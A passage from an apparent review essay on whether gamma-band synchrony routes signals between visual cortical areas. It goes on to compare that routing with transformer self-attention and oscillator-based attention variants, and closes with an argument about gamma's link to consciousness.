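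Bosman and colleagues found a higher gamma frequency in V1 for the attended stimulus, but in the human experiment the peak frequency did not change significantly with attention (p = .36). The average frequency of the whole gamma band was 51.3 Hz with attention and 50.5 Hz without, also not a significant difference.

Gamma tended to peak earlier in V1 and V2 (230 ms on average) than in V4 (300 ms), though the difference was not quite significant (p = .072). Magazzini and Singh consider this order consistent with gamma carrying signals forwards. But 70 ms is about four gamma cycles, so the difference shows at most that gamma grew more slowly in V4. Communication through coherence depends on delays of a few milliseconds within a cycle, and the experiment did not measure the phase relation between the areas. The results are good evidence that attention strengthens gamma in humans, but they do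 not show whether gamma routes signals between areas.

### Coherence from a circuit that normalizes

The by-product account would be more convincing if a realistic circuit produced the observed coherence without any part that exists to align phases. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) provides such a circuit. The circuit is based on divisive normalization, a standard model of the visual cortex in which each neuron's response is divided by the summed activity of its neighbours. Normalization resembles the softmax function that transformers use to turn scores into weights.

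The model has two areas, V1 and V2, which excite each other. Within each area, neurons amplify their own activity, and other cells adjust this amplification to keep the responses normalized. Random noise constantly disturbs this balance. Because the corrections take time, the activity overshoots and oscillates. These oscillations produce a peak in each area's power spectrum and in the coherence between the areas. At high contrast, the peak is in the gamma range.

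With a single set of parameters, and without being fitted to most of the data, Pal and colleagues' model reproduced the rise of gamma frequency with contrast, which Ray and Maunsell had used against the communication theory. When the researchers removed normalization, the peaks in both power and coherence disappeared. Stronger feedback from V2 to V1 in the model moved the gamma peak to a higher frequency. If attention acts through feedback, as many researchers think, this could explain why Bosman and colleagues found a higher gamma frequency for the attended stimulus.

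The model shows that coherence peaks could arise in a circuit whose function is to normalize responses, but it does not show that the peaks are useless. Pal and colleagues regard coherence as an emergent property of the circuit that also shapes how the areas communicate. In their model, communication was strongest at the frequencies where coherence peaked.

That finding is less surprising than it sounds, because they define communication as how well a linear formula can predict activity in one area from activity in another. For two single signals, the squared coherence at a given frequency is the share of the receiver's power that such a formula can predict. The relation is looser for a population of neurons, but the two measures are still bound to be similar. The model therefore does not test whether changing the phase would change how much a signal affects the receiver.

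Besosa, Qin and colleagues go further in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (2026), a review mainly about the hippocampus. They argue that the frequency and strength of gamma depend on local conditions such as excitatory drive and the timing of inhibition, so the brain cannot set gamma independently to route information. This is a strong objection to any theory in which the brain chooses a gamma frequency freely, but a weaker one to Fries's version, in which attention influences gamma through those same local conditions. Attention would only have to change the drive to one group of neurons enough to give that group's rhythm an advantage. But stimulus contrast changes the drive as well, so the question remains how the brain would separate its effects from those of attention.

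### Evidence that V4 gates its inputs

Defenders of the theory have tried to show directly that V4 admits some inputs and blocks others. In *Attention Selectively Gates Afferent Signal Transmission to Area V4*, Grothe, Rotermund and colleagues (2018) added a different random flicker in brightness, irrelevant to the monkey's task, to each of two equivalent stimuli. This let them measure how much of each flicker appeared in the V4 field potential. The flicker of the ignored stimulus reached V4 considerably more weakly.

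This experiment measures transmission without relying on gamma coherence between the areas, so the additive formula does not undermine it. It shows that the signal of an ignored stimulus weakens on its way into V4. Gamma phase could cause this, but so could a change in the strength of particular synapses.

A rhythm could also select an input in other ways. Akam and Kullmann (2010), in *Oscillations and Filtering Networks Support Flexible Routing of Information*, showed in a model that a receiver could extract one pathway's signal if that pathway oscillated while the others fired at similar rates without a rhythm. The receiver would filter its input for the right frequency and would not need a rhythm of its own in phase with the sender's. In the 2012 experiments, however, both stimuli produced gamma in V1, and the attended and unattended V1 groups differed in their coherence with V4. Communication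 through coherence is therefore the better explanation in this case.

The theory also requires the receiver's response to depend on when its input arrives. Lewis, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input*, found that the cortex's tendency to resonate at gamma frequencies favours input that is coherent with that rhythm. This supports the claim that timing affects the response, although coherent input might have an advantage with or without attention.

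Recordings cannot separate phase from the other quantities in the additive formula, because attention may change them all at once. Isolating phase requires delivering the same input at different moments in the receiver's gamma cycle. *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal* reports an experiment that did this by evoking an input in V2 and measuring its effect in V4. An input that arrived a few milliseconds from the best phase lost much of its effect.

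## A single current pulse in V2: does gamma phase cause selection?

In *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal*, Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025) used an electrode in the upper layers of V2 to deliver a weak current pulse lasting about a quarter of a millisecond. The pulse made a small number of neurons fire at once, and their spikes, which served as the test input, reached V4 about 9 ms later. Because the pulse came at a random time, the spikes arrived at a random phase of V4's gamma cycle, and the researchers could later sort the trials by that phase.

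Meanwhile, two macaques performed a demanding task. Three or four small shapes on a screen changed continuously into other shapes, with each change taking one second. A cue had indicated which shape the monkey should follow. When that shape returned to its original form, after two to four changes, the monkey had 510 ms to release a lever. In two-thirds of the trials, one pulse came during the second half of each change.

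In the trials used to study phase, two of the shapes were inside the receptive field of the recorded V4 neurons and competed to drive them. Only one of these shapes was also inside the smaller receptive field of the stimulated V2 neurons. The cue could point to either shape, so the stimulated V2 neurons were responding to the target in some trials and to a distractor in others.

### More misses and slower responses

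The pulses made the monkeys miss more targets. The median miss rate rose from 6.7% to 11.0% in one monkey and from 4.3% to 6.9% in the other, a relative increase of just over 60% in both. Neither monkey made more false alarms, and one made fewer.

Drebitz and colleagues then compared the quarter of the gamma cycle in which the pulse did the most harm with the quarter in which it did the least. The table shows delays relative to trials without a pulse.

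| Measure | Most effective phase | Least effective phase | No pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets missed, both monkeys | 31.9% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Delay in reaction time, monkey B | 45 ms | 0 ms | – |
| Delay in reaction time, monkey T | 70 ms | 21 ms | – |

These miss rates are not comparable with the overall ones because the phase analysis left out false alarms, used only trials with two shapes competing for the V4 neurons, and included only the 42 of 57 sessions in which pulses had increased misses. Choosing those sessions cannot by itself make misses depend on phase.

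Noise alone would produce some difference between the best and worst phases, so the researchers randomly reassigned the outcomes to the phases 10,000 times. Only about 0.2% of these shuffles produced a difference in misses as large as the real one, and the result for reaction times was even clearer. But the shuffling does not show that the pulse had no effect at the worst phase. Noise tends to make the lowest point of a curve look lower than it really is, and monkey T's responses were still 21 ms slower at that phase (p = .063).

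The results also come only from moments when gamma was strong. Drebitz and colleagues used only V4 sites where the shapes raised gamma power by at least 70%, and only pulses that came when gamma was stronger than usual for that stretch of the recording. They needed a strong rhythm to measure its phase accurately, but phase may matter less when gamma is weak.

### Extra spikes in V4

V4 neurons fired extra spikes 10 to 15 ms after the pulse, but only if the pulse came between 75 degrees before and 15 degrees after the peak of their excitability cycle, the phase at which they usually fire most. Gamma in these monkeys averaged 73.5 Hz, so this 90-degree window lasted about 3.4 ms. Drebitz and colleagues compared the response with activity at the same phase in trials without a pulse, so the normal rise and fall of firing over the cycle cannot explain the extra spikes.

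Pulses were most effective at evoking spikes 36 degrees before the peak, at slowing responses 15 degrees before it, and at causing misses 1 degree after it. These phases are all within about 1.4 ms of one another, which suggests that the disturbance in V4 caused the errors. A comparison between trials supports the same conclusion. Among pulses that arrived at the effective phase, those followed by more V4 spikes than usual slowed the response by a median of 56 ms, while the others did not slow it. Only 36 of the 141 pulses in this comparison were followed by extra spikes, so a well-timed pulse often had no measurable effect.

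The extra spikes may have slowed the monkeys by disrupting the pattern of activity in V4 rather than by increasing its amount, since the monkeys responded faster on trials without a pulse in which V4 happened to fire just as much. Drebitz and colleagues do not know whether the extra spikes briefly made V4 represent a different shape or only disorganized its activity, but they favour the second explanation, partly because the monkeys did not make more false alarms.

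### Why V4 and not V2

The pulse also disturbed V2, so the errors might have started there. If they did, the pulse should have impaired performance much more when the stimulated V2 neurons were responding to the target than when they were responding to a distractor. Drebitz and colleagues found no significant difference.

The phase results also point to V4 as the area where gamma phase matters. Gamma in V4 keeps a fairly stable phase relation to gamma in the V2 neurons that respond to the target, so V4 phase also indicates the phase in those neurons. It has almost no stable relation to gamma in the V2 neurons that respond to a distractor. If V2 phase were what mattered, sorting trials by V4 phase should have shown no effect when the pulse went to the distractor's neurons, but the effect was about as strong as when the pulse went to the target's neurons.

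The researchers also checked several other explanations. The pulses did not shift the monkeys' gaze, and they probably did not produce phosphenes, the spots of light that stimulation of the visual cortex can cause. Phosphenes usually require several hundred milliseconds of pulses, and a phosphene should have interfered more when it was near the target. The researchers also assigned imaginary pulses to trials without stimulation and found no relation between gamma phase and reaction time, so the timing of the task cannot explain the effect.

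Stimulating target and distractor neurons did equal harm, as we would expect if the synapses carrying the distractor's signals kept their strength and V4 ignored those signals because of their timing. If attention had weakened these synapses, a volley sent through them should have had less effect. This is only a hint, because it depends on the absence of a significant difference in two monkeys, and the current may have excited fibres that were not carrying the distractor's signals.

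### From phase to selection

The pulse experiment is good evidence that an input's effect depends on the gamma phase at which it arrives, as communication through coherence requires. It does not test the theory's further claim that attention selects an object by controlling that phase, because the researchers chose when the pulses came and did not change when the target's own signals reached V4.

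*Brain Research Milestone* (2025), a University of Bremen press release, describes attention as aligning the timing of nerve cells so that relevant signals arrive in the receptive window and others do not. Attention may do this, and the changes in coherence between V1 and V4 are consistent with it. To test it directly, researchers would have to delay the target's signals by half a cycle, or shift the distractor's signals into the receptive window, and see whether V4 then responded to the wrong shape.

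An artificial volley also differs from normal input. All its spikes arrive almost together, whereas natural spikes are spread over the cycle and may be only weakly locked to it. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that spikes count only if they arrive in the best quarter of the cycle, and that an input's firing rises and falls over the cycle as a cosine. The share of its spikes that count is then

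$$s = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\pi}R\cos d$$

where $R$ is the locking strength, here at most 0.5, and $d$ is the distance between the input's mean phase and the centre of the window. With $R = 0.1$, 29.5% of the spikes count for an attended input centred on the window, and 20.5% for an ignored input half a cycle later. This gives the attended input an advantage of 44%, compared with 17% for the gentler gain curve used earlier. With $R = 0.5$, the shares are 47.5% and 2.5%.

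A narrow window therefore makes selection by phase more plausible. But the size of the advantage depends on how strongly natural spikes are locked to the gamma rhythm, which could not be measured with the pulses.

The result does make it harder to argue that gamma phase has no effect on transmission and that coherence is purely a by-product of transmission, though much of the coherence measured between areas could still be one. Selection by phase is also compatible with normalization. Drebitz and colleagues point out that normalization models of attention often need large, rapid changes in the weight of each input, and that arrival phase could provide them without implausibly large changes in firing rates.

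### Earlier and later tests of gamma phase

*Gamma-Rhythmic Gain Modulation* (Ni, Wunderle and colleagues, 2016) describes the first causal tests, which used mice. Cardin and colleagues (2009) used pulses of light to impose a 40-Hz rhythm on the whisker area of the cortex, and found that the response to moving a whisker depended on when in the cycle the whisker moved. Siegle and colleagues (2014) then showed that mice detected weak touches better when the input arrived at a more excitable phase. In both experiments, the light imposed the rhythm, so it was unclear whether the brain's own gamma would have the same effect.

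Ni and colleagues tested this in V4 of two macaques. A grating produced steady gamma and then changed colour at an unpredictable moment. The signal of the change reached V4 about 42 ms later, at a random phase of the gamma cycle. The V4 neurons' response varied with that phase by a median of 21.6% of their previous firing rate, even after the researchers subtracted the variation expected from adding a constant response to rhythmic firing. Reaction times also varied with phase, by a median of 13 ms, and were shorter at the phases that gave stronger neural responses.

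Gamma in V4 is partly coherent with gamma in earlier areas, so the effect in the monkey experiment might have arisen anywhere between the eye and V4. The later pulse experiment was better placed to avoid this problem. To address it, Ni and colleagues shone constant light on area 21a, the equivalent of V4, in two anaesthetized cats whose neurons they had made sensitive to light. This produced gamma there but no appreciable gamma in area 17, the equivalent of V1. The response to a visual stimulus still varied with phase, by a median of 21.8%, so a rhythm in the receiving area was enough to produce the effect. Because the cats were unconscious, the experiment could not test behaviour.

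The researchers did not directly set the phase of the rhythm in either experiment with the brain's own gamma, so something else that varied with phase could have changed the neurons' sensitivity. Ni and colleagues reply that any such factor would have to oscillate at the gamma frequency and in step with gamma, which makes gamma itself the simpler explanation. This is a good argument, and it also applies to the V2 pulses.

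The effect looks much larger in the pulse experiment, where the extra spikes disappeared over much of the cycle. This is probably partly because signals from a colour change reach V4 over several milliseconds, so they cover a wider range of phases than an electrical volley does. Ni and colleagues also expected noise in their phase estimates to make the effect look smaller.

Gamma may not be the only rhythm whose phase matters. Ni and colleagues found that the phase of a 10 to 14 Hz rhythm in their monkeys changed the response by 20.2%, almost as much as gamma phase did, although only gamma phase significantly affected reaction time. Drebitz and colleagues found similar delays for gamma frequencies from 40 to 80 Hz and no effect towards higher gamma and beta frequencies, but they had too few data to test frequencies below 35 Hz.

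A thesis from Fries's laboratory, *Novel insights on gamma-rhythmic gain modulation and repetition-related plasticity* (Pandinelli, 2026), raises the same problem. She used a red screen to produce strong gamma in V1 of awake macaques, then flashed a black bar at random times. The response to the bar depended on gamma phase, but also on the phase of alpha, beta and faster rhythms. On a grey screen, which produced much less gamma, the response depended on phase at all the frequencies she tested. She suggests that her unusual stimuli may have contributed to the difference from the earlier study. If this is generally true, neurons are more sensitive at certain phases of several rhythms, and gamma's special role in selection would have to come from how attention uses it.

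Pandinelli cites the pulse experiment as proof that gamma synchronization is causal for "effective and selective information processing", but "selective" goes beyond what the pulses tested. No other laboratory seems to have repeated the experiment yet. The review *I Can't Hear You Both at the Same Time* describes many studies in which the phase of arrival affected neural processing, but also several that found no effect of phase on behaviour. These studies concern slow rhythms as well as gamma.

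The Bremen group has since studied natural signals, using recordings from different layers of V1. *Gamma-phase relations between neurons determine the effectiveness of information routing* (Drebitz, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that much more information about the stimulus passed between the layers when their gamma rhythms were in the best phase relation than when they were in a stable but poor one. This is closer to the routing that the theory describes, because the signals came from the stimulus and not from an electrode. But the finding is a correlation, and it concerns transfer within one area rather than the choice between two objects.

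Another conference abstract, *Attention-driven gamma-frequency modulations in V1 predict V1–V4 inter-areal synchrony*, addresses how attention might set the phase. Gamma in the V1 neurons responding to the attended stimulus was more synchronized with V4 when it was faster than gamma in those responding to the ignored one, and synchrony was higher when the difference in frequency was larger. Bosman and colleagues had found a similar difference. Attention could produce it by increasing the drive to the neurons responding to the attended stimulus, since Lewis and colleagues found in anaesthetized cats that slowly increasing the excitation of the visual cortex with light made its gamma faster and stronger. Nobody has shown that changing the frequency in this way makes V4 select a different stimulus.

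### What a missed shape means

None of these experiments measured awareness. In the pulse experiment, a miss was any trial in which the monkey failed to release the lever within 510 ms. A well-timed volley slowed responses by 45 or 70 ms, so in some misses the monkey may have seen the shape return and released the lever just after the deadline. In others, it may not have seen the shape return, may have seen it without recognizing it as the original it had to remember, or may have recognized it and failed to act. The lever response cannot distinguish these cases. The experiment therefore shows that gamma phase affects how strongly a signal influences V4 and how well the monkey performs, but leaves open whether gamma phase affects what the monkey sees.

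## Attention in transformers compared with routing by gamma

The experiments on monkeys suggest that gamma phase helps a brain area respond to one input and ignore competing ones. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, also favour some inputs over others, but they do this without a rhythm, through an operation called self-attention. Comparing the two helps to separate the job of routing signals from how the cortex may do it.

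### How self-attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates these vectors. Self-attention is the part of a layer that brings information from other tokens into a token's vector.

The layer first multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training, which gives the token's query, key and value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key encodes what other tokens' queries can match, and the value holds the information the token contributes. Training does not force the vectors to have exactly these meanings.

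To update token $i$, the layer compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ it can use. In a language model, these are token $i$ itself and the tokens before it. Each comparison gives a score,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The score is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the layer adds up the values $v_j$ in proportion to them:

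$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

Suppose a model has read "The dogs near the cat" and has to predict the next word, which should be "are", not "is". The last token, "cat", needs the information that the subject is plural. Ignoring the articles, suppose that its query produces scores of 2 for "dogs", 1 for "near" and 0 for "cat", and that one entry of each token's value vector is +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else.

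| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | +1 |
| cat | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −1 |
| near | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |

The weights are the numbers in the third column divided by their sum, 11.11. The weighted sum of the values is about +0.4, which favours "are". The singular noun pulls the result towards "is", but less strongly.

Softmax makes the tokens compete. If the score of "dogs" rises to 3, the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so "cat" loses more than half its weight even though its score has not changed. This competition is a design choice. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) reviews variants of attention, including sigmoid attention, in which each weight depends only on its own score.

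A layer usually contains several attention heads, each with its own three matrices. One head may find the subject of the sentence while another finds the previous word.

### Flexible selection over fixed connections

*GASPnet* (Alamia, Muzellec and colleagues, 2025) describes transformer attention as a way to "select and route information" based on the agreement between keys and queries. A V4 neuron with two bars in its receptive field also needs a way to select between inputs, because its wiring stays the same when attention moves from one bar to the other.

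A transformer's matrices are also fixed once training is over. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) could therefore map billions of possible connections among a model's attention heads, neurons and other components from its trained weights, without giving it any text. But how much passes from one token to another in a sentence depends on the attention weights, which the model calculates afresh for each input.

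The two mechanisms therefore have a function in common, flexible selection over fixed connections, but they carry it out differently:

| | Routing by gamma | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| What selects | The phase at which spikes reach the receiver | The match between a query and each key |
| What it selects | Spikes from one of several groups of neurons | A weighted mix of token values |
| Why competitors lose | Their spikes arrive during inhibition | The weights must add up to 1 |
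| Does timing matter? | Yes, within milliseconds | No, only the order of the tokens |
| Content or prior goal | In the experiments, a goal set by a cue | Content, including any instructions in the text |

The first column describes what communication through coherence proposes, which experiments have confirmed only in part.

Softmax resembles divisive normalization, so normalization is a better candidate than gamma phase for its counterpart in the cortex. Gamma phase could still have an effect similar to that of softmax. In the gain formula for gamma phase, the attended input's advantage ranged from 1.2:1 to 9:1, depending on how strongly it was locked. Softmax would produce the same ratios from score differences of about 0.18 and 2.2.

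The two mechanisms differ most clearly in timing. A volley of spikes that reaches V4 a few milliseconds from the best moment loses much of its effect, whereas a transformer run at half speed produces the same output. Softmax has no phase or cycle, so there is no moment when a token is closed to input.

Many transformers use angles to represent the order of tokens. In rotary position encoding, the model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The difference between their angles resembles a phase difference, but the angles are fixed functions of position. Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026) point out in *Everything in its right place* that no dynamics are involved.

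The contrast between content-driven attention in transformers and goal-driven attention in the brain is only partial. The monkeys' goal came from a cue, whereas a transformer's query comes from the token that the layer is updating. But that token's vector already contains information from earlier text, so an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect much later queries, somewhat as a goal would. Attention in the brain can also follow the stimulus, as GY's did when a target appeared in an unexpected place.

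Transformers also select in parallel on a much larger scale. With one token per word, the example sentence has five tokens, so a layer with eight heads computes 40 sets of weights for it at once. Two heads can attend to different tokens for the same word at once. The visual cortex also contains many receiving groups, but under communication through coherence each favours one input at a time. Transformers recompute the weights for each token, so they do not need to keep a selection stable, whereas phase locking has to last for several gamma cycles to be of much use.

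### Turning phase locking into attention weights

Several researchers have tried to combine the two mechanisms by building attention out of equations for oscillators. Most start from the Kuramoto model, which describes a population of oscillators that each have a natural frequency and pull one another's phases together. The earlier equation for two coupled gamma rhythms is a version of this model with two oscillators. The rhythms lock if the difference between their frequencies is small enough relative to the strength of their coupling.

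Hays (2026), in *Selective Synchronization Attention*, uses this locking condition in place of softmax. Learned matrices give each token a set of natural frequencies and a set of phases. For tokens $i$ and $j$, let $\Delta\omega_{ij}$ be the distance between their frequencies. Their coupling is

$$J_{ij} = e^{-\alpha\,\Delta\omega_{ij}^2}$$

so tokens with similar frequencies are coupled more strongly. The parameter $\alpha$, which the model learns, sets how quickly the coupling falls as the frequencies move apart. The synchronization strength is then

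$$S_{ij} = J_{ij}\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{\Delta\omega_{ij}}{KrJ_{ij}}\right)^2} \quad\text{if } \Delta\omega_{ij}\le KrJ_{ij}, \qquad\text{and } S_{ij}=0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$K$ is a learned coupling strength for the whole population, and $r$ measures how well the phases of all tokens agree, calculated like the coherence measure $C$ but with one arrow per token. The square root is the cosine of the phase difference at which the two oscillators would settle, so it is 1 if they are then in step and 0 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. Dividing each $S_{ij}$ by the sum over all tokens gives the attention weights.

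Suppose that $Kr = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and that three tokens differ in frequency from the reading token by 0, 0.5 and 1. The first has a strength of 1 and the second 0.73. The third has a coupling of 0.61, less than its frequency difference of 1, so it does not lock and its strength is 0. The weights are 0.58, 0.42 and 0, whereas softmax can make a weight very small but never exactly zero.

Hays presents communication through coherence as the theoretical foundation of this method, but the resemblance is limited. The phases affect the weights only through $r$, which is the same for every pair of tokens, so two tokens with the same frequencies get the same weight whatever their phases are. The method therefore selects by similarity of frequency, whereas selection in the theory of gamma routing depends on arrival phase.

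The formula also makes every token its own best match, because its frequency difference from itself is zero. In the example sentence, "cat" could therefore never give "dogs" more weight than it gives itself. Separate queries and keys avoid this restriction, because a token's query does not have to match its own key.

Hays has not trained a model with this attention on any task. In a speed test, a standard transformer block processed 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tokens per second as the version that compares all pairs. That version needed 1.1 to 4 times as much memory as the standard block. Hays attributes the difference in speed partly to unoptimized code. With random initial weights, most pairs of tokens lock, so it is unknown how many exact zeros a trained model would produce.

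### Selecting first and synchronizing afterwards

Nunley kept softmax and put synchronization into the next step. In the model that Nunley (2026), in *Kuramoto Attention*, describes, each token's vector is a list of phases. The scores are high for tokens whose phases agree, after learned adjustments, and softmax turns them into weights as usual. The layer then pulls each phase $\theta_t$ of the reading token towards the corresponding phases $\theta_u$ of the tokens it attends to:

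$$\text{pull on }\theta_t = \sum_u A_{tu}\sin(\theta_u-\theta_t)$$

The $A_{tu}$ are the softmax weights. For fixed weights, this is exactly the coupling term of the Kuramoto model. A second learned factor sets the size of the pull and can reverse it, pushing the phases apart.

Nunley trained models of about one million and five million parameters (the learned numbers in a network) on computer code and on Wikipedia text, and compared them with standard transformers of the same size. The table gives the average number of bits each model needed to encode the next byte of held-out data, so lower is better.

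| Data | Parameters | Kuramoto Attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 million | 1.246 | 1.231 |
| Code | 5 million | 1.130 | 1.142 |
| Wikipedia text | 1 million | 1.637 | 1.616 |
| Wikipedia text | 5 million | 1.465 | 1.456 |

Kuramoto Attention was slightly worse than the transformer at one million parameters and slightly better on code at five million. The result for text at five million is less clear, because one of the six runs went wrong early in training and raised the average. The median run was slightly better than the transformer's (1.449 against 1.452). All the differences are close to 1%, and these models are tiny compared with current language models, so the results show only that the two perform about equally at a small scale.

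Synchronization did help within this design. When Nunley replaced the pull on the phases with ordinary learned values, the one-million-parameter model needed 0.25 more bits. But a standard transformer does about as well without a pull on phases, so this result does not show that attention in general benefits from synchronization.

In the trained model, the phases of the tokens that each token attended to agreed almost perfectly, while the phases of the whole population spread out from layer to layer. This resembles the selective coherence between V4 and the attended neurons in V1. But in the model, synchronization follows selection by softmax, much as in the by-product account of coherence in the cortex. The new phases also enter the scores in the next layer, so synchronization affects later selection too.

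Pulling tokens into agreement is an odd way to predict text, since a model needs to know what comes after a similar passage. In *Attention as Frustrated Synchronization*, Nunley (2026) therefore pulled each token towards the tokens that follow the ones it attends to. At one million parameters, this model outperformed a tuned transformer on text and code, mainly because it was better at copying from far back in the text.

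### Attention as a tuned receiver

Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas replaced softmax with an oscillator that acts as a receiver. Every earlier token is an oscillator too, and its frequency falls as it gets older. The current token sets the receiver's own frequency, and so the age of the tokens it responds to best. It also has a query, which determines how strongly each token drives the receiver. The weight of token $j$ is

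$$a_j = \frac{K^2G_j^2}{(Kr)^2+\Delta_j^2}$$

where $G_j$ is the match between the query and the token's value, $\Delta_j$ is the difference between the receiver's frequency and the token's, $K$ is the coupling strength and $r$ is how much of the incoming signal is in phase with the receiver.

If the coupling is strong enough, the receiver locks and $r$ takes the value that makes the weights add up to 1. If it is too weak, $r$ is zero and the weights add up to less than 1. With a single token, the receiver locks when $KG$ exceeds the frequency difference. For example, if $K = 1$ and the difference is 0.5, a token with a match of 0.8 locks the receiver and gets a weight of 1, while a token with a match of 0.3 does not lock it and gets a weight of 0.36. Softmax would give a lone token a weight of 1 either way. The receiver can therefore respond weakly when nothing relevant is available, whereas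 softmax without an extra mechanism returns an average of whatever tokens are there.

Arola-Fernández and colleagues derive the weights, their sum and the locking threshold from the equation for the receiver. Their only approximation is to ignore the fluctuations that arise when tokens at different frequencies drive the receiver together. They checked it by simulating the receiver directly. The error shrank in wider heads (those with longer vectors) when the receiver could separate the tokens by frequency. Under the conditions of a trained language model, a head's output differed from the formula by 10 to 20%.

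The query's match with each value and the falling frequency of older tokens are design choices rather than derived results, so selection by content is an assumption in the model, as it is in softmax. The derivation also applies only to the paper's own layer. It shows that an oscillator can do what attention does, but not that softmax in existing language models is an oscillator, although the paper's full title contains the phrase "attention is a radio head".

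Describing tokens as radio stations and the query as an antenna is an analogy that makes the equations easier to follow, as is the comparison with a person following one voice in a crowded room. Arola-Fernández and colleagues cite evidence that rhythms in the auditory cortex follow the attended speaker, but they did not test any neural data. Their receiver also selects mainly by content and frequency, which is closer to the filtering that Akam and Kullmann proposed than to selection by arrival phase.

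The model's predictions held in small trained networks. On a task that required finding an earlier token and copying the one after it, the share of answers within the receiver's locking range predicted accuracy at every text length. On simple children's stories, the receiver nearly matched softmax at the training length of 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) was 9.4, against 80 for softmax with rotary positions. This comparison favors the receiver, because the long texts were unrelated stories joined together and the receiver's weights fade with distance. Arola-Fernández and colleagues found that softmax with a simple penalty for distance also worked on longer texts.

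### Equations for oscillators and physical oscillators

Arola-Fernández and colleagues ran all their tests on digital computers. Their layer solves directly for the state the receiver would settle into and uses the resulting weights, without simulating the receiver over time. Hays's method also goes straight to the final state, while Nunley's updates the phases once per layer.

Pasqualetti and Guo (2026), in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, want to run attention on physical oscillators, such as electrical circuits, because exponentials and sums over all tokens use energy on digital hardware. In their design, a digital computer calculates how strongly to pull each oscillator towards a set of fixed reference points. Once the oscillator settles, a simple normalization turns its angles to the reference points into attention weights. A separate calculation shows that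 the oscillator reaches the same state from almost any starting point.

Pasqualetti and Guo have so far tested this design in software, using the formula for the settled state. It matched softmax at recognizing spoken keywords when both had the same information about position, and both got about 90% correct. In a very small model that had to match verbs to subjects, training failed in 3 of 50 runs with this design and 12 of 50 with softmax. Softmax was better at predicting text, although the gap narrowed when each oscillator had more dimensions. Pasqualetti and Guo do not claim that their design is a direct model of the brain.

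Allibhoy and Pasqualetti write that digital models that reproduce brain processes are "merely simulating them". The oscillator models are also simulations in this sense. A digital chip stores a phase as a number and changes it when the program reaches that instruction, so one simulated gamma cycle could take a microsecond or an hour. The chip's clock is a physical rhythm, but it also runs programs that select nothing. If engineers built the network of Pasqualetti and Guo from physical oscillators, each one would physically lock to the fixed reference points, and how fast it settled would matter. The network would then have a physical rhythm, though not a gamma rhythm in neurons.

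A system can therefore route information selectively with or without oscillation, so the success of softmax is no evidence against gamma routing in the cortex, where neurons have to work with inhibition and conduction delays. To find out what gamma does there, we need experiments that change the timing of neural signals, such as those with pulses in V2.

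## If gamma routes signals, does it keep a link to consciousness?

Transformers select information without any rhythm, so gamma may be just the cortex's way of doing a similar job. That suggests a deflationary argument, one that treats gamma as ordinary machinery:

1. Gamma's role in the brain is to route attended signals.
2. Routing signals is not sufficient for consciousness.
3. Other systems, such as transformers, route signals without gamma.
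4. Therefore, gamma has no special link to consciousness.

All three premises are at least partly right, but the conclusion also requires an assumption about what consciousness depends on, and theories of consciousness disagree about that assumption.

### Testing the steps

The evidence supports premise 1 for at most some gamma activity. The pulses in V2 showed that an input's effect depends on gamma phase, but they did not show that attention selects objects by controlling that phase. Gamma also varies with picture quality, and in the experiment with faint gratings, one gamma signal rose when people saw the gratings, whether or not they were attending to them. If gamma has several roles, an argument about its routing role does not cover the others.

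Premise 2 has good support from people who select signals they do not consciously see. GY responded faster to cued targets even when he did not report noticing them. But "routing" can mean sending a signal from V1 to V4, or sending it to whichever brain system makes a content conscious, if there is such a system. GY's results show that some routing happens without awareness, but signals from the unnoticed targets may never have reached that system. The results therefore cannot show that routing a signal there is not enough for awareness.

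Transformers are weak evidence for premise 2. They route information, and many people assume they are not conscious, but whether an AI system could be conscious is in dispute. Anyone who denies that transformers are conscious needs a reason, and some reasons undermine the conclusion. If transformers lack consciousness because they lack the physical dynamics of a brain, then those dynamics matter for consciousness, and gamma is one of them.

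Premise 3 is true, but it concerns routing and not consciousness. Aircraft fly without feathers, yet a pigeon that loses its feathers cannot fly. In the same way, gamma could be indispensable to human awareness even if machines route signals by other means. How much the argument achieves depends on what a "special link" is:

| Claim about gamma | Effect of the premises |
|---|---|
| Gamma is sufficient for awareness | They count against it, if routing is all that gamma does |
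| Human awareness needs gamma | They leave it open, because awareness may need routing and the brain may have no other way to route |
| Every conscious system needs gamma | They count against it only if some system without gamma is conscious |

The last row creates a difficulty for anyone who relies on transformers, because these systems must be unconscious to support premise 2 but conscious to refute the claim that every conscious system needs gamma.

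### Attention and consciousness as separate processes

The deflationary argument is strongest if attention and consciousness are different things. Christof Koch, who had proposed the 40-Hz hypothesis with Crick, defended the view that they are with Naotsugu Tsuchiya in *Attention and consciousness* (2007). Their first argument was that the two have different functions. Each eye sends the brain roughly a megabyte of information per second, and attention selects a small part of it for full processing. Consciousness, they surmised, summarizes the current state of the organism and its surroundings for the brain areas that plan. They concluded that attention and consciousness cannot be the same process.

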